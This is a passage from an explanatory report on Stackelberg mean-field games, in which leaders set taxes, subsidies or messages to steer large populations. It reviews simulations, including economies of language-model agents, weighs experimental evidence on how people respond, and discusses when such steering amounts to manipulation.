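G is the weight society gives to extra income for people above that level, and α is larger when many people earn about that much relative to the number who earn more. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%. If G is 0 and α is 2, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a tax rate of 67% and an elasticity of 1 gives 33%. Mi and colleagues estimated the elasticity at about 1 from behaviour inside the simulator, so their "Saez tax" may differ from the rate the formula would give for a real country.

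The table gives the simulated GDP per head and the number of years that each economy lasted, up to a limit of 300.

| Policy | GDP per head, 100 households | Years | GDP per head, 1,000 households | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 10.1 trillion | 300 | 9.7 trillion | 300 |
| AI Economist, households first trained to copy real data | 4.2 trillion | 300 | No result | No result |
| Saez tax | 2.3 trillion | 300 | 0.64 trillion | 101 |
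| US federal schedule | 0.49 trillion | 290 | 141,000 | 1 |
| AI Economist, households trained from scratch | 126,000 | 1 | No result | No result |
| No intervention | 137,000 | 1 | 141,000 | 1 |

The learned policy has the highest GDP at both sizes, but these figures can't be forecasts. If the unit is a dollar, four people under the learned policy would produce more than the entire United States. The GDP figures mostly reflect which economies survived. Those that failed within about a year have a GDP per head between 100,000 and 150,000. An economy would have to grow from there by about 6% a year for 300 years to reach 10 trillion per head.

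An economy's survival seems to depend more on how its households behave than on its taxes. In a separate comparison with 100 households and a government that followed a fixed rule, the economy lasted one year when households acted at random. When households copied real data, it lasted 217 years on average, and GDP per head was 2.6 million times higher.

The results for the US schedule support the same conclusion. With 1,000 households, it produced the same GDP per head, to three digits, as no intervention. Both economies failed in the first year, so the schedule had little time to affect the outcome. The real United States has had a federal income tax since 1913, so the immediate collapse is better evidence about the simulation than about the tax.

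This also makes the comparison between policies hard to interpret, because a fair test requires households to be equally good at responding to each tax schedule. The AI Economist runs were far from meeting this condition. The initial learning rate, which controls how much a program changes at each update, was 300 times higher for the government than for households. Zeng and colleagues instead change the leader's policy most slowly.

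The experiment is more informative as a test of algorithms. When 100 households had to learn from scratch, the method of Mi and colleagues kept the economy going for all 300 years, while the next best method averaged 76 years. The gap narrowed when households first learned to copy real data. GDP per head was then higher than under the closest rival by 36% with 100 households and by 42% with 1,000. The method is clearly more stable than its rivals, but its GDP advantage is moderate when they are also stable.

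GDP is also a poor indicator of welfare in this simulator. With 100 households, GDP per head under the learned policy was 21 times as high as under the US schedule, but total welfare, the sum of the households' utilities, was only 3% higher. The AI Economist with pre-trained households had slightly higher welfare than the learned policy (97.2 against 96.9) with less than half the GDP.

### Growth against equality

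With 100 households, the Saez tax produced the most equal society. Its Gini coefficient for wealth, which is 0 when everyone owns the same and 1 when one person owns everything, was 0.38, compared with 0.53 for the learned policy. With 1,000 households, the learned policy produced a more equal society than the Saez tax, with a coefficient of 0.51 compared with 0.73.

Mi and colleagues weighed growth against equality by scoring each policy on the logarithm of GDP per head, adjusted for the wealth Gini with a weight varied from 0 to 10. The Saez tax scored better than the learned policy only at weights of 8 or more, and they conclude that the learned policy is best unless a society cares a great deal about equality.

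That threshold depends on the simulator's extreme differences in GDP. The learned policy's GDP was more than four times that of the Saez tax, whereas real tax reforms usually change GDP by a few percent. If GDP differed by only 1% and the Gini coefficients stayed the same, the Saez tax would score higher at any weight above about 0.07. The experiment therefore gives little guidance on how much growth a real country would give up for more equality.

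### Households that do not follow the model

Real households may not behave as the algorithm recommends. Mi and colleagues tested this by mixing households that used the learned behaviour with others that copied real data, in shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. At every mixture, households that used the learned behaviour had higher utility, income and wealth than the others. GDP fell as the share of households copying real data rose, because these households typically worked less.

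Mi and colleagues conclude that their method still works when some people depart from it, and that governments should encourage households to pay more attention to market information. However, if households that behave like real ones could gain by changing their behaviour, real behaviour is not an equilibrium of the simulated economy. This may be because people make mistakes, or because the simulator is wrong about what they want. Someone who works less to care for a parent may look irrational in a model that counts only consumption and leisure. Telling these explanations apart would require looking at how households respond when taxes change, as well as how much they work and save. Mi and colleagues warn against rashly applying the work to the real world.

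### Carbon taxes and producers who compete or cooperate

In energy policy, the followers are often firms. *Deep Learning for Stackelberg Mean Field Games via Single-Level Reformulation* (Laurière, 2024) gives the example of a regulator seeking the best carbon tax on electricity producers. René Carmona, Gökçe Dayanıklı and Mathieu Laurière developed such a model, in which each producer balances reliable but polluting fossil-fuel plants against wind and solar power, whose output is uncertain. They compare producers who compete with producers who cooperate, then add a regulator who sets the tax.

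The best tax can even change sign depending on whether producers cooperate. Suppose each producer sells f units of fossil-fuel power at a production cost of ½f² and pays a tax of τ per unit. The price is 10 − F, where F is average output, and each unit causes climate damage of 2.

A competing producer takes the price as given and chooses output f = 10 − F − τ, so average output is (10 − τ)/2. Without a tax, it is 5. The best output is 4, given the value of electricity to consumers, the cost of production and the climate damage, and a tax of 2 achieves it. A regulator who overlooked that the price rises as output falls would expect the same tax to cut output to 3.

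The best tax here equals the damage from one unit, as the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. A regulator who knows the damage can set this tax without predicting how producers or prices will respond. A regulator with a different goal, such as cutting output to exactly 3, which takes a tax of 4, needs a model of the response. A leader-follower model is therefore more useful in climate policy when the government is aiming for a fixed quantity of emissions than when it is pricing damage.

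If the producers instead cooperate to maximise their joint profit, average output is (10 − τ)/3. Without a tax, it is about 3.3, which is already below the best level. The producers hold back electricity to keep the price high. A tax of 2 would reduce output to about 2.7. The regulator would have to pay a subsidy of 2 to raise it to 4.

Papers on mean-field control often call the cooperative outcome a "social optimum". Here it is optimal only for the producers, who form a cartel at the expense of consumers. In the contacts example, the residents who cooperated were also the only people affected, so no such conflict arose.

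### Investment in renewable energy

Dayanikli (2026) includes renewable energy among the problems that suit mean-field games, because many producers decide how much to invest and affect one another through the electricity price. Solar farms in the same region generate power at the same hours, so each new farm lowers the price they all receive. Investors therefore have less reason to build where others have built, which makes multiple equilibria less likely than in the models of opinions and conformity.

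Commitment is the greater difficulty, since a solar farm takes decades to pay for itself. Suppose building k units costs an investor ½k², the price is again 10 minus average output, and each unit of solar power avoids climate damage of 2. Without support, investors build 5 units on average, but the best level is 6. The government can raise the average to 6 by promising a subsidy of 2 per unit of power sold.

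Once the farms exist, however, the government could cancel the subsidy and save the money without losing any capacity. Investors who expect this will build only 5 units. This is the same time inconsistency as in the opinion campaign, but here the government can avoid it simply by paying the subsidy as a grant when the farm is built, which leaves no later payments to cancel. It can't do the same with a carbon tax, because the tax's effect on investment depends on what investors expect the tax to be in ten or twenty years.

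### Paying households to use less electricity

Electricity companies can also save money by persuading customers to use less when power is expensive. Romuald Élie, Emma Hubert, Thibaut Mastrolia and Dylan Possamaï studied contracts for this purpose. The leader is a producer who can observe each household's consumption but not the effort behind it. The producer wants consumption to be lower and less variable, while shocks such as the weather affect all households together. Élie and his coauthors proved that the producer can benefit from basing each household's contract on other households' consumption as well as its own.

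A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a household's effort a reduces its consumption by a, causes it discomfort worth ½a² and saves the producer a. The producer pays b for each unit below a set baseline, so the household chooses a = b. But consumption also varies for reasons the household can't control. Its private circumstances contribute a variance of 0.25, and the weather contributes a variance of 1. Let the household dislike risk, so that it values an uncertain payment at its average minus half its variance.

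A higher b makes the household try harder but also exposes it to more risk, and the producer has to compensate it for that risk. If the payment depends only on the household's own consumption, the best b is 1/(1 + 1.25), or about 0.44, and the total gain is 0.22. If the payment instead depends on how the household's consumption compares with the average household's, the weather cancels out because it affects both equally. The best b then rises to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the total gain to 0.40.

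This contract uses the population average but avoids the problem that weakened the tax on a city's total infections. A household that saves one more unit receives the full 0.8, because its payment still depends on its own consumption, which barely affects the average. The average only removes the effect of luck that all households share. But the producer needs a meter in every home and has to record consumption continually.

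### Electricity rates for homes with solar panels

A utility can change rates for all its customers instead of writing contracts. In *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games*, He, Liu and Chen (2025) study a utility that sets rates for a large population of households, some of which have their own energy resources, such as solar panels. Their algorithm alternates between learning the households' best response and improving the rates. They tested it on an energy market and found that the learned rates can achieve economic efficiency.

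They also want rates to be equitable, which is hard because customers share the cost of the network. Suppose the network costs $60 a month for each household, and every household buys 600 kilowatt-hours. A charge of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour covers the cost. If half the households install panels and buy only 200 kilowatt-hours each from the grid, the charge has to rise to 15 cents. Households without panels then pay $90 a month towards the network, while those with panels pay $30.

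The higher charge also makes panels more attractive. Avoiding 400 kilowatt-hours of network charges saves $40 a month if nobody else has panels, $60 if half the households do, and $120 if everyone does. If panels cost $50 a month, net of the value of the energy they produce, there are two stable equilibria, one in which nobody installs them and one in which everybody does.

A utility in this position can't assume that a given set of rates will lead to only one outcome. *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games* proves that a unique stationary equilibrium exists for one leader and one follower under certain regularity conditions, then extends the framework to a large population. The feedback between households appears only in the larger game, because a single customer would pay the whole cost of the network and could not shift any of it onto others.

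The utility could remove the feedback by charging every household a fixed $60 a month for the network, so that the benefit of panels no longer depended on how many neighbours had them. But a pensioner who uses little electricity would then pay as much towards the network as a large family with a heated pool.

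## Do real populations respond as the models assume?

Nobody appears to have published results from applying a policy computed from a Stackelberg mean-field game to a real population. Zeng and colleagues and Dayanıklı and Laurière tested their methods on simulated followers. Li, Yu and colleagues used real ride requests in their ride-hailing study but simulated the drivers. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from other fields, where researchers have studied how people respond to infection, to determined minorities and to political messages. Their results bear on individual assumptions of the models.

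### Do people take care before a government orders them to?

The epidemic models assume that people weigh their own risk of infection and reduce their contacts without being told to. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) examined this in the United States during the first months of Covid-19, using phone records of customer visits to more than 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. It compared similar businesses in the same commuting zone, an area where people live and work, but on opposite sides of a state or county border where only one side had a shutdown order. Customers on both sides faced much the same outbreak, so a difference in their visits should reflect the order.

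Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and the orders explained only 7 of those points. Goolsbee and Syverson also found that visits began to fall before the orders took effect and were closely tied to the number of Covid-19 deaths in the county. Customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. A mean-field model requires this kind of response, which depends on what others are doing. When states repealed their orders, visits recovered only modestly.

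This voluntary response was far larger than in some of the epidemic models. In the model of Aurell and colleagues, fear of infection reduces contacts by at most 5%, even when a fifth of the population is infected. Americans voluntarily gave up about half their shop visits when far fewer people were ill, though shop visits are not the same as contacts. The model predicts the right direction but may understate the size of the response by a factor of ten. A government that relied on it would attribute to its guidelines caution that people would have shown anyway.

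The border comparison may understate what governments achieved. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that households may read a lockdown as a signal of how serious the outbreak is, whether or not anyone enforces it. California issued the first statewide order on 19 March 2020. If that order alarmed people in places without orders, the comparison counts their caution as voluntary. Still, other American studies found similar results to the border comparison. *Japan’s voluntary lockdown* reviews several, including one that found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed their schools and states that had not.

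Orders had a more visible effect in *Covid-19 restriction policies and shopping streets*, which found 45–50% fewer passers-by just after each of two lockdowns began than just before. The first lockdown came with new advice to keep a safe distance, which was already in force when the second began. Since the two falls were about the same size, the advice seems to have added little in the short run, though it may have worked more slowly. This fits poorly with models like that of Aurell and colleagues, in which people are content to follow a new guideline as soon as the government announces it.

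Restrictions can still help when people are already cautious by choice. Syverson told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that people take precautions only until the inconvenience equals the benefit to themselves, and so don't fully count the harm of infecting others, as in the contacts example. Phone records show that people cut back, but not how much more they should have cut back.

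### Can a few informed people lead a crowd?

In the models with fixed interaction rules, a controller steers the crowd through a few of its members. Dyer, Ioannou and colleagues tried this in *Consensus decision making in human crowds* with 40 groups of eight people, who walked about inside a circle 10 metres across. Most of them received a slip of paper telling them to stay with the group. In 20 of the groups, one or two people received a different slip in some trials, telling them to go to a numbered point on the edge without leaving the group. Nobody could talk or gesture, and nobody knew who had which slip.

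Groups with informed members reached the edge sooner and nearer to the target. In the other 20 groups, informed members had targets on opposite sides of the circle. When one side had more informed members, it generally decided the direction. On three occasions a group split, and the experimenters reminded its members to stay together and ran the trial again, whereas a government can't restart a population that has split.

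Dyer, Johansson and colleagues (2009) then studied crowds of 100 and 200 people in *Leadership, consensus decision making and collective behaviour in humans*. The table gives the results for 200 people, as Wu and Sun (2014) report them in *Computer Simulation of Leadership, Consensus Decision Making and Collective Behaviour in Humans*.

| Informed people | Share of the crowd that arrived | Time |
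|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | 5% | 222 seconds |
| 10 (5%) | 89% | 250 seconds |
| 20 (10%) | 100% | 75 seconds |

These figures are anecdotal because only one crowd of this size took part, but they fit the earlier result that a controller needs a fixed share of a large population when its members have no special weight. One informed person in eight can have an effect, but five in 200 were too few.

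A recent experiment offers much more data on small groups. Coucke, Dorigo and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-n decision making by human groups*, ran 554 trials in which 7 to 10 people steered identical vehicles around a virtual landscape. They had 100 seconds to gather on the largest of four sites and could communicate only by moving. In some trials, an arrow pointed two members of the group to the largest site. Those groups succeeded 98% of the time, however hard it was to judge the sites by eye. Groups without informed members did little better than the 25% expected by chance when the sites were hard to tell apart and people could see their sizes only from close by.

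Following the informed members was in everyone's interest here, because the whole group earned a reward for choosing correctly. Dyer's walkers had instructions to stay together. Both experiments showed that a few informed members could lead people who had a reason to follow. They did not show whether people would follow somebody towards a goal they dislike, such as getting a vaccine they distrust.

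People also depart from the modellers' rules in ways that affect the result. Wu and Sun simulated Dyer's groups of ten with rules for walking, staying close and avoiding collisions. In the simulation, groups arrived soonest when both informed people started in the centre. The real groups were faster with one informed person in the centre and the other at the edge, taking about 14 seconds instead of 21. The simulation left out that a person in the middle of a real group is hemmed in and needs time to find the target.

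### How large must a committed minority be?

Changing a habit is harder than choosing a direction, because the first people to change lose something. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and both typed a name for the same pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different one.

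In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other members were using it. The largest confederate minority that failed to spread the new name was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, the first failed and the second, which had one more confederate, succeeded.

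A simplified version of the model that Centola and colleagues used explains how a quarter of a group can move the rest. Suppose each person uses whichever name came up more often in their last 12 meetings. Let C be the committed share of the group and s the total share using the new name. Let F(s) be the chance that the new name was the more common one in 12 meetings, counting ties as half. In equilibrium,

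s = C + (1 − C)F(s).

With C = 0.21, the equation has a solution at about s = 0.23, so the campaign stalls with about 2% of the other members converted. With C = 0.25, the only solution left is s = 1. A few people happen to meet several confederates in a row and switch, which makes the new name more common and leads others to switch too. The tipping point lies between 24% and 25%. In the researchers' simulations, it was 24.3% for large populations.

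The threshold is so low because people have limited memory. In the experiment, they saw only their own partners, and a model that gave them a memory of 9 to 13 meetings correctly predicted 80% of their choices. In the imitation model of Vyas and colleagues, by contrast, everybody sees what the whole population does, so a manufacturer has to win over more than half of all buyers before the rest follow.

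This is good evidence that people can respond to one another much as a mean-field model assumes, and that a population can have more than one stable equilibrium. But nobody in the experiment cared which name won. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure and that emotional attachment to a habit can add resistance. Even at 25%, a government would need 250,000 committed people in a city of a million.

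Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested a related model without confederates. People's preferences gradually moved away from an established norm, and each person had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the penalty for standing out. A threshold model, in which a person's willingness to deviate depends on how many others already have, correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the experimental societies. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and kept a norm that harmed them. An optimistic leader, who assumes that people will reach the better equilibrium, would have been wrong about these groups.

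### Can a message change how people vote?

The opinion campaign relied on a message that reaches everybody at once. Robert Bond, James Fowler and colleagues ran the largest test of such a message on 61 million adult Facebook users on the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010. About 60 million saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had said they had voted. About 600,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw no message. The researchers then checked a sample of users against public voting records.

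The reminder with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message. The plain reminder had no measurable effect. The researchers estimated that the experiment produced about 340,000 additional votes, 60,000 of them directly and 280,000 through friends influencing one another.

If these estimates are right, social influence multiplied the direct effect by more than five, compared with only 1.8 in the opinion campaign with λ = 1. The experiment supports the assumption that people respond to what others do and suggests that the response can be stronger than in that example. But the estimate for friends rests on more assumptions than the estimate of the direct effect, and the direct effect was small. An effect that small may still be useful to a leader who can reach 60 million people, but probably not to one with a budget for a single city.

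Getting people to vote is also easier than changing whom they vote for. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in the United States, nine of them their own. Their best estimate of the effect of contact on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes persuaded people at first, but the effect faded before they voted. Persuasion also worked in rare cases where a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign put a lot of effort into finding persuadable voters. Most of the evidence concerns visits, calls and letters, with much less on television and online advertising.

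These findings matter for the opinion models because the best policy depends on how strongly people respond. The health authority's planned message stopped being worthwhile when people responded less than about a quarter as strongly as expected. In a general election, the best estimate of people's response to persuasion is close to zero, so the optimal campaign would be to send nothing. People may be easier to persuade on matters where they have no firm view, but a leader would need to measure that first. The simulated advertiser of Salhab and colleagues won over most of a population, a far larger effect than any experiment in Kalla and Broockman's review found.

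### Do populations of language models respond gradually?

Testing a whole population costs far less if its members are computer programs. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) ran small economies of agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic. Qian pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and the rules for judging them before running the experiments.

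In each run, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 places numbered 0 to 15. Place k paid g(12 − |k − 12|), so the reward rose steadily from nothing at place 0 to a peak of 12g at place 12. A controller who wanted the agents at place 0 paid a bonus γ there. Agents also earned a little for choosing the same place as their neighbours. A smooth mean-field law predicted that

average distance from place 0 ∝ Vg/γ,

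where V is the variance of the agents' positions. If V stayed the same, doubling the bonus would halve the distance. Qian tried three values of g with three values of γ, running each combination eight times. The table shows the average distance from place 0.

| Bonus at place 0 | Peak reward 3 | Peak reward 8.4 | Peak reward 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
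| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

Whenever the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all 20 agents went to place 0 and stayed there. Otherwise they nearly always gathered at or near the peak. For some bonuses below the peak reward, the outcome could depend on chance. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven runs ended near the peak and one ended almost exactly at place 0.

The formal result for the smooth law was "cannot answer", because the law applies only if the agents remain spread out. Qian had required a variance of at least 5.31, a quarter of what random scatter would give, but the agents clustered so tightly that the variance stayed at or below 4.85 in all 72 runs. In an earlier test with a much smaller language model, the agents had scattered almost at random and ignored the incentives.

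Qian concludes that interventions on such populations either switch them to a different stable pattern or do nothing measurable. This is a sound warning against assuming a gradual response, but it is a weaker challenge to mean-field games than it appears, because all 20 agents were copies of one model with the same payoffs. A mean-field game with identical followers also predicts a jump. In the app example, the response became gradual only when residents had different private tastes. The experiment tested a population of nearly identical members, which is rare among people but may be common where many copies of one AI system act in the same market.

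Qian compared two changes from a starting point of a bonus of 6 and g = 0.7. Raising the bonus by 0.5 did not move the agents to place 0, while lowering g by 0.5 moved them there in all eight runs. But lowering g cut the peak reward from 8.4 to 2.4, which is twelve times as large as the change in the bonus, so the comparison doesn't show that removing a bad incentive works better than adding a good one. The table shows that a large enough bonus works too. Qian labels this part of the study exploratory. Other limits are the tiny population, the single model family and the short runs of 18 rounds.

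### What does a match with Bluesky data show?

Larger artificial populations can learn their behaviour from simple rewards. Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, trained 1,000 agents to guess whether a hidden value was 0 or 1. Some received a noisy private clue, and all saw their neighbours' latest guesses. An agent could also wait. Its reward was

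α × accuracy + (1 − α) × agreement with neighbours,

where a correct guess or a match earned 0.1, a wrong guess or a mismatch cost 0.2, and waiting earned nothing.

Agents who cared mainly about agreement learned to give the same answer from the first step, whatever the evidence. Seier and colleagues considered this convention unrealistic and prevented it by randomly swapping the labels 0 and 1 for each agent. In doing so, they chose between equilibria for the population, as modellers often have to.

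Each agent also learned how much attention to give each neighbour, and Seier and colleagues compared these patterns with real data. They collected 1,000 accounts from the machine-learning community on Bluesky, a social network, and measured one user's attention to another by the share of the other's collected posts that the first had liked. For each account, they calculated whether its neighbours gave it more or less attention than an equal split would. The agents' pattern came closest to the real one at α = 0.2, when 80% of the weight was on agreement.

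The comparison used data on who pays attention to whom, not on anybody's opinions or how they changed, so it doesn't show that people are 80% conformist. A like may express friendship or amusement as easily as influence. Simple formulas, including one that uses only the overlap between two users' contacts, did nearly as well as the trained agents. The model also failed to reproduce the pattern among 475 members of the US Congress on X, perhaps because politicians seek influence as well as accuracy and agreement. The match makes strong conformity a plausible guess for one online community, but it gives no evidence of how that community would respond to a leader, since the model has none.

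A simulated population can settle into stable behaviour without reaching a Nash equilibrium. Seier and colleagues took three agents from a trained population and retrained each one while the others stayed the same. Their rewards rose by up to 20% on average, with the largest gains when rewards depended mostly on accuracy. If agents can still gain that much after a million training steps, a leader should allow for residents who are some way from their best response, as Guo, Hu and Zhang recommend.

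### Which assumptions hold up?

The best-supported assumption is that people respond to danger and crowding without being ordered to. It held across a whole country in behavioral data. Epidemic and traffic planners can reasonably rely on it if they also use data to estimate the size of the response. The assumption that people conform has good support in small groups whose members gain from coordinating, and some support in evidence from Facebook. The conformity experiments also confirm that a population can stay in one equilibrium when another is available, which is the most troublesome feature of the theory.

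Models of persuasion have the weakest support. A minority can lead people who want to be led or who don't mind where they end up, and a message can prompt people to do something they were already inclined to do. None of this evidence suggests that a leader can move a population to a chosen opinion on a contested political question.

The leader's advantage depends on people believing an announced policy and adjusting to it before it takes effect, but this assumption remains almost untested. American shoppers stayed at home before Covid-19 orders required them to, but apparently mainly because they feared the virus. An authority could test the assumption directly by announcing the same future road charge in a random half of its districts and recording its forecast of drivers' responses in advance. If drivers there changed their habits before the first payment was due, and by about as much as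 forecast, that would be the first real evidence for the model's assumption about the leader's influence.

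## What would make it legitimate to govern with such models?

Even if people respond exactly as a model predicts, a government still has to decide where to steer them and how. The leader's objective is an input to a Stackelberg mean-field game, so the same equations give the best policy whether a government wants healthy citizens or obedient ones.

### Who chooses the objective?

In the vaccine campaign, the health authority had its own target, an average opinion of 1, and gave no weight to the discomfort its message caused. A leader could instead care only about the followers. Most governments would probably say they do something in between, and the result then depends on the weights. Suppose the authority adds w times the residents' average discomfort to its own cost. Apart from a constant, that discomfort is 0.2u², so the authority minimises

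(0.2u − 1)² + 0.04u² + 0.2wu²,

and its best message is u = 1/(0.4 + w). If w is 0, the message is 2.5 and the average opinion moves to 0.5, as before. If w is 1, the message is about 0.7 and the average moves only to 0.14. Data on how residents respond can't settle which w is right, because w expresses how much the authority's goal is worth compared with the residents' comfort. A modeller who types in a value makes that judgement for the whole city.

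Residents also cannot work out the objective from the policy. Suppose another authority has no target and cares only about residents and the cost of the campaign. It believes each resident gains 6 for every unit rise in the average opinion, because more neighbours get vaccinated. It minimises 0.2u² + 0.04u² − 6 × 0.2u, and its best message is also 2.5. To tell the two authorities apart, residents would have to see the objective and the evidence for the figure of 6.

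Even a leader who cares only about the followers has to decide what is good for them. The philosopher Judith Lichtenberg points out that steering people towards their own good without force assumes a coherent account of their best interests, at least in some cases. Mi and colleagues compared taxes using different weights on equality, which at least lets readers apply the weight they prefer.

### Influence that works only in secret

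An announced tax works because people know about it. A driver who has never heard of a road charge won't change route to avoid it. But people in a crowd may follow controlled individuals only as long as those individuals seem to act for themselves. In the experiments of Dyer and Centola, participants did not know which members of their group had special instructions.

Suppose the health authority pays popular residents to deliver its message. The weight of the message, κ, is 0.25 while people think these residents speak for themselves, and 0.1 once they know about the payment. Each unit of message then moves the average by 0.09 instead of 0.2, and the authority's lowest possible cost rises from 0.5 to 0.83. The cost with no message is 1, so disclosure cuts the gain from the campaign from 0.5 to 0.17, which means about two-thirds of the gain came from concealment. A real authority could measure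 this share by labelling the messages for a random half of the audience.

### What counts as manipulation?

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts say manipulation bypasses people's reasoning, tricks them or pressures them. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) reviews the accounts most relevant to governments. Robert Goodin defined manipulation as power used deceptively and against what the target would otherwise have wanted. Alan Ware, and later Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, focused on concealment, where people don't realise how someone is influencing them.

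The secretly paid residents fit both definitions if they change what people would otherwise have thought. The original vaccine campaign fits neither, since everyone knows who sent the message. But Noggle objects that these definitions miss nagging, peer pressure and appeals to the habit of following the crowd, all of which can be done openly. This objection matters for opinion models because so many of them rely on conformity. The vaccine campaign pressures people by making dissent uncomfortable rather than persuading them with arguments. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), defines manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice, and the campaign would also count as manipulation under that definition.

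Some accounts of manipulation include tactics that change people's situation instead of their minds, such as redrawing electoral districts. Taken literally, such accounts could classify every tax as manipulative, which seems too broad. A tax that a parliament passes openly is coercion and needs to be justified as coercion.

The publicity test, which Thaler and Sunstein take from the philosopher John Rawls in *Nudge*, avoids some of these disputes. It forbids a government to choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. Thaler and Sunstein support the test partly because exposure would embarrass the government, but more importantly out of respect for citizens. *Publicity in morality* (2010) defends the idea against Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, and reports that Rawls traced it to Immanuel Kant.

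A government could pass this test too easily. It might gladly defend its policy of paying popular residents and still leave every individual post unlabelled. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* argues that a policy can satisfy Rawls's principle and still be unacceptable. A stricter test would be whether the policy still works when the people it targets know about it at the time. The labelling experiment would measure this.

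### Should a government steer opinion at all?

Sunstein argues that nudges, which steer people but leave them free to choose otherwise, respect people's agency, are generally transparent and often educate. Defenders also argue that no presentation of a choice is neutral. A surgeon has to describe an operation's odds somehow, and patients are more likely to agree to it if told that 90% survive than that 10% die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not justify every deliberate influence, just as the inevitable bumping on a crowded train does not entitle a passenger to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

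A better defence of persuasion is that a government sometimes knows something true that people need to hear, or can help them reach an outcome that none of them can reach alone, such as 6 contacts each during the epidemic. In those cases, persuasion is milder than a penalty because people can ignore it.

But steering opinion differs from steering traffic, because in a democracy public opinion is supposed to help choose the government's goals. Suppose opinions before the vaccine campaign are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and residents support the authority's target if their opinion is above 0.5. A quarter of them do. If the campaign then raises every opinion by 0.5, half of them will. The authority can claim twice as much public support, although it has told nobody anything new. And if the vaccine turned out to be harmful, falling confidence would be a useful warning, but this authority would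 treat it as an error to correct.

Noggle argues that manipulation undermines the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. *Power to Nudge* examines the related worry that nudging puts citizens under "alien control", in which some people can impose their will on others. It concludes that governments can avoid this if nudging is transparent and under democratic control. This solution works well for pension defaults but less well for political opinions, because a government that can move voters' opinions weakens the control voters have over it.

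### Paid messengers in New York

New York City uses messengers of this kind. *Bodega cats, voting rights, and freezing the rent* (Schiffrin, 2026), a report for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, examines the city's work with social media influencers, drawing on posts, public documents and 15 interviews. The mayor's office runs a group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for unpaid influencers who pass on its announcements. Pilot programmes promote city policies on issues such as tenants' and immigrants' rights, and established campaigns pay influencers to post about voting, health care and sanitation.

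Marketing agencies hire the paid influencers, and Schiffrin found that the payments were not transparent and the videos were inconsistently labeled. Columbia Journalism Review's *Mayor Mamdani’s Friendly Influencers and the Funding of Public Messaging* (2026), an earlier account of the same research, gives fees of $5,000 to $20,000 per campaign. Some posts carry the tag "#paidpartnership", while others use "#NYCVotesPartner", which does not mention money. One communications staffer said that people were more likely to stop and watch an influencer "without realizing it's an ad", so at least one person running these campaigns sees concealment as part of why they work.

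The city has good reasons to use influencers. A former city official told Columbia Journalism Review that $50,000 buys ten influencers but only one or two television advertisements, and staff say influencers reach people other media miss. City Hall told Schiffrin that any creator can apply to join the Signal group, including critics of the mayor. The influencers also have more freedom than the controlled individuals in the models. Unpaid influencers decide what to post, and paid ones can refuse to put the city's announcement early in a video. Staff judge success mainly by the share of viewers who react to a post, so they don't know whether the posts change what people do.

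ThePrint reports that Grace Rauh of the civic group Citizens Union saw nothing wrong with City Hall working with influencers but objected that it had done so privately. Hell Gate's *Ancient Blogger Explains Mamdani's New Influencer 'Scandal'* attributes part of the outcry to professional insecurity but also calls the city's record-keeping questionable. Clear labels and a public list of contracts would solve much of the problem without ending the campaigns. They would not settle what the campaigns' objective is, because the same video can inform residents and make the mayor more popular, and the Signal group grew out of one that had supported the mayor's election campaign.

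### The case for guiding opinion in China

China's leaders state openly that they want to guide public opinion. The China Media Project's *Guidance of Public Opinion* traces the policy to orders issued after the crackdown on the June 1989 protests. One of the policy's working rules makes the media responsible for bringing public opinion into line when it differs from the Party's position. In the models' terms, that position is the target, and the media steer the population toward it.

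Xi Jinping made the official case in a February 2016 speech, published in English as *The Media Should Be Politically Sound* (Xi, 2025). He argued that the right tone unites people in a common cause, and that constant negative reporting can turn minor incidents into a real threat to morale and cohesion. He told officials to accept scrutiny and criticised those who cover up problems, but he also said that criticism of major policies should go through internal channels instead of the media. His central premise is that the Party "has no special interests of its own", which, if true, means that the leader's target can never conflict with the followers' welfare.

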